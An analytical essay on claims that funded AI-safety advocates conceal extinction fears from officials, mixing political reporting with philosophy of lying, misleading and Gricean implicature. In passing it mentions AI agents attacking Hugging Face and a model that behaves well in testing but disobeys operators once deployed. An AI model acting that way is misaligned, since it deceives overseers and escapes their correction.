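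The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes a closer link to the people who wrote the chip controls. While in the Biden White House, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research center that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy had given the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021 and was almost its only funder. Buchanan became "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions, according to Semafor.

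Here too, the paper suspected a commercial motive. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Buchanan told the paper that he had always worked to keep the United States ahead in AI and to make the technology safe. He said that in the White House he answered only to Biden and senior staff. The paper cautioned that his ties did not prove that donors had dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

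### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, extended the allegation from government staff to public opinion. He claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. By her estimate, those donors have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. She concludes that the movement is "a top down one" with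 no grassroots base.

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways, including press freedom and recent economic growth, that the gap is very weak evidence of the effect of one group of donors.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better test, which is whether the public worries about the same things as the billionaires. He said that most people who worry about AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaires talk about other things. The Seismic Foundation's finding that the public ranks existential risk last among its AI worries is consistent with this. A billion-dollar campaign about extinction would therefore have failed to make it the public's main worry.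 Sacks could reply that the donors were deliberately promoting the nearer worries, which would be recasting on a very large scale, but he would need more evidence than a list of grants.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson also replied, saying that AI had enormous potential and posed "some unprecedented risks", which leaders across the political spectrum recognised. The statement was true but did not mention extinction, and some of the foundation's staff described the danger in much stronger terms.

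### After the resignation of Jacob Coxon

US officials took up the accusations in September 2026, shortly after Jacob Coxon, a software engineer, resigned from Anthropic and went on a media tour to warn that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. While Trump was calling the danger a hoax, the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner).

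Hegseth and Michael were attacking an ideology more than exposing a secret, since Coxon was already warning of extinction on television and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published his own fears about loss of control. Forlini suggests that opponents of regulation attacked effective altruism to discredit a much broader public anxiety before it led to legislation. Polls taken afterwards suggest that this did not work.

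Forlini also reports that the administration feared a slowdown in AI could bring down the stock market. If that fear drove the policy, the administration was recasting its concerns too, since the Pentagon's slogan did not mention share prices. But the evidence, as with effective altruists and chip controls, is a journalist's account of a group's motives, which is not enough to show that any particular person had a hidden agenda.

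Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, directly alleged concealment. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay for The Free Press, Sankar (2026) called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and said Americans deserved to know about it. He likened its adherents to Lenin's vanguard, a small group claiming special insight into the future and the right to make others comply. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'Attempted Coup'*, he also used Bankman-Fried as a warning, since Bankman-Fried had promised to give away his fortune to protect humanity but was stealing from his customers.

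Sankar's essay opens with Coxon, who was telling every interviewer what he feared. Sankar thinks people have not heard the philosophy behind that fear. He says effective altruists see no reason why one country, or even one species, should take precedence, and that they weigh countless future generations against our own children. The distinction between the fear and the philosophy is real, because a senator might agree that AI could escape control and still want to know that her adviser gives no special weight to Americans. But this applies only to advisers who hold those views, and a person can fear extinction without any of them, since most people have ordinary reasons not to want to die along with everyone they know.

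In October, the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang claimed that effective altruists exploited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and Coxon's resignation. Two members of Congress introduced AI bills within days of the attack's disclosure, and Wang notes that both had taken donations from Anthropic.

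The letter's two supporting organisations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, get the closest attention. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. He later worked for a philanthropy that had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds.

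These ties make it likely that the organisers knew one another and shared much of their outlook, but they do not establish premeditation. The attack on Hugging Face was a real event that the organisers did not cause, and a congressman who writes a bill two days after hearing of it may simply have been alarmed. Advocates may well have had proposals ready for such an event, as lobbies usually do. The letter itself acknowledged the organisers' support, so their role was not secret.

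In 2017 Hedley was an adviser at OpenAI, where he gave executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race through a coalition of AI laboratories. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the New Yorker's account of the presentation. Wang could have cited this history as another tie between Hedley and Amodei, who had hired him. But it also shows that Hedley had been arguing for something like the letter's proposal for nine years, to people who disagreed with him.

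### Who was behind the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston examined the interests behind attacks on AI safety. Using AI tools, Johnston collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted the attacks into nine types, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking safety to the "woke left". Each type rose sharply right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with ties to the White House or the AI industry, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the political group Leading the Future.

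Johnston was writing for Model Republic, an outlet that sides with people who warn about AI, and he founded a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies over safety. He concedes that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism. He also found critics with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who dismiss the warnings as industry hype.

Johnston and Wang offer the same kind of evidence. Both show that people with shared interests and funders said similar things shortly after a major event. A coordinated campaign would produce that pattern, but so would many people reacting to the same news. Anyone who finds Johnston persuasive on industry coordination should find Wang's case about the other side at least somewhat persuasive.

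The industry's political funding is well documented. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes Leading the Future as a network of super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The network presents itself as committed to American leadership, but its backers also stand to make a great deal of money if AI goes unregulated. If money is their main reason and they speak only of America's lead, they are doing what Sacks accuses effective altruists of doing. They may also sincerely believe that what is good for their investments is good for the country, and the list of donors is not enough to tell which is true.

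### The charge from the left

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making, has published the fullest version of the charge that talk of extinction serves the AI industry. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) begins with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies do something new: they draw attention to the harm their products might do one day, so that the products' current harm looks small and only the companies seem able to control the danger.

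Kayser-Bril's main example is from 2023. In March, executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. European lawmakers were then negotiating the AI Act, with discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information in mind. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Moments later, she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken the Act.

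Kayser-Bril acknowledges that he is inferring the motive. He thinks it less likely that executives met in secret than that each noticed how well the story worked. The broken moratorium is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone.

Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, argued in October 2026 that several versions of this theory are clearly false. In these versions, companies warn of extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract from present harms, or to get rules that shut out smaller rivals. His first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. Geoffrey Hinton left Google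 in 2023 to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, risking about $2 million in shares.

(The Philadelphia Inquirer's report that most experts see no scientific support for the fear is hard to square with this survey, unless the important word in it is "imminent". A 10% chance with no date attached is a different claim.)

Alexander's second argument is that Amodei could hardly have invented his fear of superintelligence in 2023 to weaken the AI Act, because he had voiced it years earlier. A 62-page record of a 2013 debate shows him discussing the dangers with other people worried about them. He did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that AI companies would have to cooperate on safety.

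This rules out the idea that Amodei is pretending, but much of Kayser-Bril's case still stands. A sincere warning can distract legislators, and a company can profit from its founder's sincere beliefs. Alexander's evidence is about why people speak, while Kayser-Bril is at least as interested in what happened after they spoke. His evidence for those effects is one sequence of events in Brussels, which may have had other causes, such as European worries about falling behind the United States.

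Other critics differ over whose beliefs need exposing. AlgorithmWatch's own position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), is milder than Kayser-Bril's article. It takes both long-term and present risks seriously and objects mainly to weak analysis at both extremes. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, accuses AI's promoters of concealment. She argues that SpaceX's pitch to investors depends on the claim that superhuman AI is close, and that mainstream debate treats such claims as fact while the odder beliefs behind them go unmentioned. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants AI stopped and thinks the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies to do it.

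### Four claims that people run together

Sacks says effective altruists are trying to cripple the AI industry, and Williams says they are too friendly with it. Both start from the same donors and organisations. They can disagree so completely because the charge of a hidden agenda contains four separate claims:

1. Donors fund a network of people who work on AI policy.
2. People in the network share an extinction-level concern.
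3. They hide it from the officials and voters they want to persuade.
4. The policies they support are therefore wrong.

The funded network exists, and its own members published much of the evidence for it. Cruz cited Open Philanthropy's website for the RAND grants, and Wang found Encode AI's backers on Encode AI's own website. But the network is not necessarily a conspiracy. Weiss-Blatt's map covers hundreds of separate bodies, from university laboratories to blogs, and Roytburg notes that they use similar language without necessarily coordinating.

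Concern about extinction from AI is real among the funders but less consistent among the people they fund. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum (as lukeprog) that since 2010 his own view has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone probably dies or loses nearly all power. He is less sure once he takes other people's judgement into account. He also said that his team looks for projects likely to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Horizon's fellows, by contrast, include published sceptics. People who share the concern also disagree about what to do. Some want a pause, which Amodei rejects.

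The accusers have the least evidence for their claim of concealment. They rely mainly on grants, job histories and donations, which can show that someone had a motive but not what they told others about it. Good evidence would be a fellow telling friends that she feared extinction but telling her senator that she didn't, or a memo advising staff to avoid the subject.

The better evidence comes from inside the movement. Akash described pressure from colleagues in Washington not to speak plainly, and John Sherman described his "side roads". Critics could also cite Muehlhauser's post, in which he calls the chip export controls "arguably" progress on worst-case AI risks. He credits such progress to dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years", many of whom had read about AI risk long before. Some of the people who worked on the export controls were therefore probably concerned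 about loss of control, although the Commerce Department did not give it as a reason.

People can work behind the scenes without hiding their beliefs, since someone could spend years on a chip rule, never give an interview, and still tell every official she works with why she cares about it. Muehlhauser does not say what people doing this work told officials. He says that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should argue it "loudly and repeatedly", which suggests that he was not organising a cover-up. But his openness on a forum that few congressional staffers read does not show that any particular office knew what its fellow's funder believed. Whether the fellow should have told the office is a question about disclosure rules.

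The evidence supports the claim that there is a funded network whose leading donors, and some of whose members, fear extinction from AI. It also supports the claim that some of them habitually put other reasons first. It does not support the claim that they have a general policy of deceit.

Even if the evidence did show a hidden agenda, the policies could still be right. Whether export controls slow China's military does not depend on what Buchanan or Muehlhauser hoped for. Adelstein made a similar point about the donors, arguing that the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Suspecting a hidden agenda also doesn't settle which policy is right, because people who share the suspicion draw conflicting conclusions from it. Cruz wants less regulation of AI, while Kayser-Bril wants governments to get on with regulating present harms.

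Motive matters when the listener has to take a claim on trust. A staffer usually can't judge for herself whether a new model would help a novice make a pathogen. If the adviser who says it would help would want the same testing law for another reason, she has good reason to ask a biologist with no stake in the law. She has the same reason to seek a second opinion when a lobbyist for Leading the Future tells her the law would give China the lead.

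## Does leaving out one's main reason mislead?

The hypothetical adviser mainly fears AI takeover, but she spoke to the Senate staffer only about bioweapons. She believed everything she said. Whether she misled the staffer depends on what the staffer now believes and whether her choice of words caused that belief.

### Lying, deceiving and keeping quiet

An advocate who says nothing about AI takeover is not lying by philosophers' usual definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to tell someone something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. That requires a statement, so a "lie of omission" is not a lie. Some writers disagree, including the psychologist Paul Ekman, who counts withholding information in order to deceive as lying.

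Silence can still be a statement if everyone understands it as one. In People v. Meza, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror kept his hand down when a truthful answer to a question required raising it. The court treated this as a false "no", and therefore as perjury, but nobody had asked the adviser a comparable question.

Deception is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, so a true statement can deceive. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call this paltering. The adviser would be paltering if she talked about bioweapons to make the staffer think that takeover didn't worry her.

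An advocate who leaves out her main reason probably just prefers that the subject not come up. Some philosophers hold that keeping a person ignorant isn't deceiving them, since someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is doesn't hold a false belief about it, as someone who thinks it is Riga does. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan take a stricter view, on which you can deceive people by allowing them to acquire or keep a false belief. For instance, you might let a friend believe a news story that your company's chief executive resigned for health reasons, when you know that the company forced him out for mismanaging funds.

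Whether the adviser's silence is deception therefore depends on what the staffer concludes from it. If she forms no opinion about the adviser's other fears, the adviser has kept her in the dark. Chisholm and Feehan would call it deception if she concluded that the adviser considers bioweapons the worst danger from AI, and the adviser could see her thinking so.

An adviser who avoids an outright lie may not deserve much credit for it. In *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, Jennifer Saul examines President Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky that "there is no improper relationship". This present-tense statement was true if the affair was over, but many listeners would have taken him to mean that there had never been one. Saul argues that misleading people in this way is generally no better morally than lying to them.

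One common reply is that misled listeners are partly responsible because they drew the false conclusion themselves. Saul argues that a mugger is no less guilty when the victim carelessly wandered through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on show than when the victim kept to safe streets. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews wasn't convinced, since a mugging victim doesn't have to do anything, whereas a misled listener has to form the belief. But that objection doesn't help the adviser much, because a staffer with half an hour and no background in AI has little chance of working out what the adviser left unsaid. Saul does allow that misleading may be better than lying in special settings, and Times Higher Education's review gives the witness box as an example. In a friendly meeting, though, the staffer may not know to ask the further questions that a lawyer can put to a witness.

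In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler defends the ordinary view that lying is worse than misleading. She argues that words keep their meanings only because speakers generally follow a convention of truthfulness, and that a liar takes advantage of this convention without doing a fair share to maintain it. There is therefore always one more reason not to lie than not to mislead. Yet Berstler also thinks that misleading is usually wrong. In one of her cases, a professor who hates his student spots a devastating error in the student's work and tells him only, "You raised such important questions." The professor hopes the student will embarrass himself by presenting the work at a conference, and nobody would think much better of the professor because his remark was true.

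Even philosophers who take the distinction between lying and misleading seriously would want to know more than whether each of the adviser's sentences was true.

### What "because of bioweapons" implies

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how people convey more than they literally say. He argued that people in a conversation normally assume they are cooperating and expect each other to be as informative as its purpose requires. He compared this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two. A speaker who quietly gives less information than the conversation requires is liable to mislead.

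Suppose the adviser says, "We need this rule because of bioweapons." Her words literally mean only that bioweapons are one reason for the rule. The staffer will probably assume they are the main reason, because a helpful expert would have mentioned a more important one. The staffer may also infer that the adviser would stop asking for the rule if the danger of bioweapons went away.

If an advocate's main worry is extinction from AI, saying "Bioweapons are one reason for this rule" leaves room for other reasons, but saying "Bioweapons are what worries me most" would be a lie.

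Whether the adviser misleads the staffer depends as much on her question as on the wording of the answer. If she asked whether a chatbot could really help someone make a pathogen, an answer about pathogens is complete, and she has no reason to draw conclusions about the adviser's other fears. If she asked what the senator should be worried about, an answer that mentions only bioweapons implies that they are the adviser's main concern, when they aren't. If she asked why the adviser supports the bill, leaving out most of the adviser's motive misleads her.

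Cooperation doesn't require people to share all their aims, though. Grice pointed out that two people mending a car may each be planning to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. The adviser and the staffer can likewise work together on a testing bill while wanting it for different reasons. (Whether the adviser would want the bill for bioweapons alone is a separate test of her honesty.)

Grice also described speakers who openly opt out, for instance by saying their lips are sealed. The adviser could say, "I have bigger worries about these models, but bioweapons are the part that concerns your committee." This takes a few seconds and avoids a lecture on takeover. The staffer can choose whether to ask about the bigger worries, but she won't think she has heard them all.

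### Is hiding a belief a kind of lying?

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, took a much stricter view in their 2023 post *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that hiding your beliefs in a way that predictably leads people to believe something false is lying, whatever your intentions.

In conversations about pausing AI, too many researchers, investors and politicians reasoned in the same way. They thought it would be great if AI progress stopped, but believed it wouldn't. They feared that saying they wanted it to stop would make them look extreme, and that nobody would then listen to their more modest proposals. So they would be tactical about what they said, while avoiding outright lies.

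The post's main example was support for "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies set safety conditions for developing more powerful models. Leahy and Alfour claimed that many people in AI safety endorsed these policies loudly while privately believing that a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. These people also privately believed there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die if progress continued, according to the post. When Leahy and Alfour called for a stop, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. If Leahy and Alfour were right about their colleagues' private beliefs, those colleagues' silence had made the two of them look like cranks.

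The objection most relevant to the adviser came from a commenter on the post who had recently spoken to a number of AI policy workers while evaluating a grant. The commenter thought most people who argued for AI rules on the basis of bioweapons did believe in that danger, but guessed that many of them feared takeover more and talked about bioweapons because the argument was easier to defend. The commenter didn't consider this lying, because people in politics normally leave many of their beliefs unsaid. But if someone asked them directly about takeover and they understated the risk as they saw it, that would be a lie.

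That is a reasonable place to draw the line, but the commenter suspected, without specific evidence, that many of the same policy workers would give a misleading answer if asked. The silence itself also troubled the commenter. Some advisers thought superintelligence might transform the world by 2028 and were talking to officials who might be able to do something about it, but didn't say so for fear of losing credibility.

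Another commenter compared AI policy to nuclear disarmament. Nobody accuses people of lying when they campaign for a partial reduction in nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be even better. The analogy works because everybody knows that disarmament campaigners would like world peace. The commenter admitted that there was probably less common knowledge of this kind about AI. This concession is significant because a staffer who can guess what a disarmament campaigner has left out may have no idea what the adviser has left out.

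A third commenter objected that the definition covers far too much. The commenter takes iron supplements once a week and rarely mentions it, so most people they meet presumably have a false belief about the commenter's diet. By the post's definition, that would be a lie. But nobody makes decisions based on a stranger's iron supplements, while a senator may decide which AI bills to support based on what an expert seems to be worried about. The commenter wondered whether only people with a lot of influence over the AI debate had a duty to say that they wanted progress to stop. An adviser a Senate office relies on has some of that influence, at least within the office.

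It is also unclear how many people were hiding the belief that Leahy and Alfour attributed to them. One commenter gave rough estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe under different policies:

| What governments do | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| No particular intervention assumed | 35% |
| A pause on scaling by executive order in 2024 | 25% |
| A good regulator enforcing something like scaling policies, set up in law in 2024 | 5% |
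| A full international halt, including hardware, for ten years or more | 3% |

Somebody with these estimates could recommend regulation instead of a pause without concealing anything, since they think regulation would achieve nearly all of the benefit. They would fear AI but disagree with Leahy and Alfour about what to do. Another commenter pointed out that the heads of the main AI companies had all signed the statement on extinction risk. The post was asking for a further step, a public declaration that AI development should stop.

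Alfour later clarified that he was using "lie" to mean any communication, including omissions and misdirection, that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He accepted that people can lie by accident, and that lying is sometimes justified, as when a murderer asks where your friend is hiding. This makes the definition easier to defend, but it also weakens the accusation, because calling someone a liar is much less damning if the word also covers honest mistakes and justified secrets.

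One of Alfour's readers asked who was supposed to predict that a statement would mislead. Listeners who could predict it would make allowances and wouldn't be misled. This is a serious problem for a blanket rule against omission, because the same omission can mislead one listener and not another.

### What the staffer should conclude

Simple arithmetic shows how much the listener's expectations matter. Suppose that before the meeting, the staffer thinks there is a 30% chance that the adviser fears takeover. She expects advisers who fear it to be fairly open, and to talk only about bioweapons 20% of the time. She expects other advisers to talk only about bioweapons 90% of the time, and to bring up takeover the other 10%, perhaps for completeness.

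The adviser then talks only about bioweapons. Out of 100 advisers like her, the staffer would expect 30 to fear takeover, and 6 of those 30 to talk only about bioweapons. She would expect 63 of the other 70 to do the same. The chance that this adviser fears takeover is therefore

6 / (6 + 63) ≈ 9%.

The staffer's estimate of the probability that the adviser fears takeover has fallen from 30% to 9%, even though the adviser does fear it.

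Now suppose that advisers who fear takeover usually keep quiet about it, and talk only about bioweapons 80% of the time. If the staffer knows this, she will expect 24 of the 30 to do so, and the calculation becomes

24 / (24 + 63) ≈ 28%.

Her estimate has hardly changed, because the adviser's silence gave her almost no evidence of what the adviser fears. She is uninformed about it but not badly mistaken.

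The staffer is misled when advisers usually keep quiet about takeover but she expects them to be open. She then puts the chance that a silent adviser fears takeover at 9%, when it should be 28%. Her error is even larger if she tries to estimate how many advisers in the whole profession fear it. Of the 100 advisers, 13 mention takeover, of whom 6 fear it and 7 don't. If she expects candour, she would expect 10 advisers to mention it if none feared it and 80 if all did. From 13 mentions, she would conclude that only about 4 in 100 advisers fear takeover, when the real number is 30. Leahy and Alfour were complaining about this harm, which can happen without anyone lying.

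Real staffers don't do these calculations, and many won't think about the adviser's private fears at all. But they can still be misled about the world. If every expert they meet talks about bioweapons, they may reasonably assume that experts consider bioweapons the main danger.

Leaving out one's main reason misleads most where people expect candour. If a company's lobbyist, a think-tank analyst and a fellow in a staffer's own office all talk to her about bioweapons and never mention AI takeover, the fellow misleads her most, because she expects the fullest account from a colleague. She can infer little from the lobbyist's silence.

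Expectations also change over time. In early 2023, a staffer who had barely heard of AI takeover would have had no reason to notice an expert leaving it out. Now that company chiefs discuss it in public, she may well assume that an expert who omits it isn't worried. In a federal agency, where voicing the fear means contradicting the president, an official's silence is very weak evidence of what they believe.

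### "I do not know"

People who defend omission often add that the adviser would tell the truth if asked. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post said this wasn't what happened in practice, citing Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. According to the commenter, a Senate committee asked Matheny directly how concerned we should be about catastrophic risks from AI, and he replied, "I don't know."

The official record of the 8 March 2023 hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2023), gives a somewhat different question. Just before closing the hearing, Gary Peters, the committee's chairman, mentioned the "apocalyptic, scary stories" that people told about AGI. He then asked each of the three witnesses what risks AGI posed, how likely it was in the near future, and how fast it was coming.

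Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, left the question of likelihood to her more technical colleagues, saying she never wanted to make a prediction on a congressional panel. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said AGI didn't keep him up at night, because he expected more powerful systems to cause the same harms that are already occurring.

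Matheny, who spoke last, said that he didn't know and that it was a really hard question. He said some measures would be important whether AGI was nearer or farther away than people thought. He suggested standards backed by independent tests or audits, tracking where large amounts of computing power were going, and building policymakers' knowledge of AI.

The innocent reading is that Matheny meant he didn't know when AGI would arrive. Peters had asked about timing, and Matheny's next sentence was about timing. Grice describes a similar case, where a speaker can't be as informative as the listener would like without saying things he lacks evidence for. Nobody had good evidence in March 2023 about when AGI would arrive, so "I do not know" was an honest answer even for somebody who was very worried about it. Another witness had just declined to forecast, and nobody has accused her of hiding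 anything.

But Peters had also asked what the risks were, and Matheny didn't name any. If he did fear loss of control, he could easily have said so here, especially since the previous witness had just told the committee that AGI would bring nothing new to worry about. A direct question makes silence more misleading, because listeners expect people who are worried to say so when asked. Peters could reasonably have concluded that the head of RAND had no strong views on the subject.

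Matheny's other remarks that day don't settle whether he was choosing an accepted frame or just talking about his field. His written testimony lists earlier jobs on the White House National Security Council and in the intelligence services. In his opening statement (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, 2023), he described AI as a special challenge for national security because private companies were driving a technology that moved faster than government could adapt. He was much more forthcoming when Peters asked about biological and chemical weapons, saying that countries such as China greatly concerned him and that AI could make it much quicker to enhance pathogens.

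The case against Matheny depends on what he privately believed, but the commenter offered only a "best model of Matheny's beliefs" and quoted nothing he had said. The same commenter wasn't sure that the answer was a lie, and added that people in the field considered Matheny unusually open. Another commenter found the answer disappointing but thought it a stretch to call it lying. That seems right, because Matheny gave an incomplete answer to a broad question and there is no evidence that he said anything he believed to be false.

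### The view from Washington

Leahy and Alfour's post also prompted *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a 2023 dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and a former Conjecture employee who had moved to Washington. The former employee had once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but had become more sympathetic to people working with government.

One reason was that takeover takes a long time to explain, because there are many steps between the idea that AI might seize power and a recommendation about, say, licensing. The former employee was often tempted to mention extinction briefly and then move on to something true that was closer to the recommendation, usually misuse by terrorists or foreign adversaries. Other staffers had also warned that talk of extinction would be poorly received, and the former employee had heard second-hand of a congressional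 office that took someone less seriously after they raised it. Habryka didn't object to this. He often had to simplify his own work for contractors and donors, and they often misunderstood it anyway.

The former employee was more concerned about tone. A typical briefing on AI policy might mention that AI has immense potential and immense risks, that China could misuse it or that it could get out of control, and that government should balance innovation and safety. The speaker has mentioned loss of control, but doesn't sound like someone who thinks everybody might die. A staffer who hears about it in half a sentence, in the same tone as everything else, will probably conclude that the speaker isn't especially worried about it.

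The choice of words can have the same effect. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about attempts to manage which ideas the public finds respectable, recalls that many people in the movement used to say "global catastrophes" when they meant extinction. Its author admits doing this too. A listener could easily take the phrase to mean something like a severe pandemic or a financial crash. It describes a much smaller fear, even though using it looks like the most candid step on the five-step scale, putting the same concern in other words.

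Habryka's main objection was to secrecy about beliefs and connections. He said people had asked him not to discuss their views on existential risk or their links to effective altruism. He had also heard from a number of effective altruists in Washington that colleagues were recruiting like-minded people into important policy jobs and asking them to play down how well they knew each other. They said those who talked about it openly were punished. The former employee had similar stories from outside Washington. A few people in AI governance had told the former employee that they would play down their friendship if anyone asked how they knew each other, and that they wanted the former employee to do the same. These are one side's recollections, and *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* names none of the people involved.

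The two of them tried to work out what was acceptable. The former employee disliked it when people played down their fears or their ties to effective altruism, or told everybody to avoid the media in case they embarrassed the cause. It seemed more or less fine to leave extinction out of a meeting when it would take too long to explain. On ties to the movement, the former employee settled on a compromise that people don't have to bring them up, but should be honest about them if asked and shouldn't ask others to play them down.

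That last condition matters a great deal for the staffer. If she knows that many advisers keep their fears to themselves, she can make allowances, as in the calculation that left her at 28%. But she can only learn this if somebody tells her. When advisers also ask their friends and colleagues to keep quiet, she is likely to go on expecting candour and end up at 9%.

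## When is putting advice in the audience's terms legitimate?

Suppose the adviser next meets a Pentagon official who buys software for the armed forces. He can't regulate AI companies or negotiate with China, but he decides which AI models run on military networks and what tests they have to pass first. Hearing that AI might wipe out humanity doesn't help him make either decision. If she tells him instead that a model may behave well in testing and then disobey its operators on a live network, he can demand evidence about that risk from the companies that want his contracts.

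The main defence of putting advice in the audience's terms, or audience translation, is that governments divide up their work. A defence official needs to know what a risk means for defence, and a health official what it means for hospitals. People accept this in other fields. An epidemiologist who expects a deadly flu pandemic will talk to a school superintendent about closures and sick teachers, and the superintendent won't feel deceived when he later reads her estimate of the worldwide death toll.

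There is also a democratic argument for putting advice in an official's terms. Officials get their priorities, directly or indirectly, from elected politicians, and nobody elected the adviser. If she insisted that the Pentagon official rank dangers as she does, she would be asking him to put her priorities ahead of those of the people he answers to. But this argument justifies her approach only if his priorities affect what she recommends. If she would recommend the same thing to any official, and mentions defence only because he works at the Pentagon, she can't claim to be serving his mandate.

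Some people in AI safety also argue that many US policymakers would see both "AI could cause a national security crisis" and "AI could kill everyone" as reasons to act immediately, so an adviser loses little by using the milder phrase. They concede that she still has to explain the threat, because an official who hears "national security emergency" may think of China or a war. "Kills everyone" is more specific, but it also leaves out how an AI system would come to take over. They tentatively advise talking about a national security emergency, or about AI overthrowing the US government, and then explaining how that could happen.

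Two officials can be equally alarmed about AI and want opposite policies, because one fears that China will build powerful AI first and the other fears that an American company will lose control of the AI it builds.

### Advising and advocating

In his book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes between advising and advocating. The distinction depends partly on the role of experts in a democracy, and Pielke contrasts two views of that role, according to a review in *American Scientist*. In the view he names after James Madison, scientists act like any other interest group and use their knowledge to support the side they favour. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, scientists tell decision-makers what the options are.

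Pielke describes four roles for experts. A pure scientist does research and stays out of policy. A science arbiter answers factual questions, as the expert committees on vaccine approval do. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, usually to one preferred outcome. An honest broker tries to widen or clarify the choice. Pielke said in a University of Colorado (2023) podcast that policymakers sometimes want to hear their options rather than the expert's preference. His usual example of an honest broker is a travel website such as Expedia, which shows the available trips and leaves the choice to the traveller.

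According to the Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?*, Pielke considers all four roles, including advocacy, important as long as scientists are open about which one they occupy. He objects to a fifth, the "stealth issue advocate", who hides advocacy "behind a facade of science", as he wrote on his blog (Pielke, 2015).

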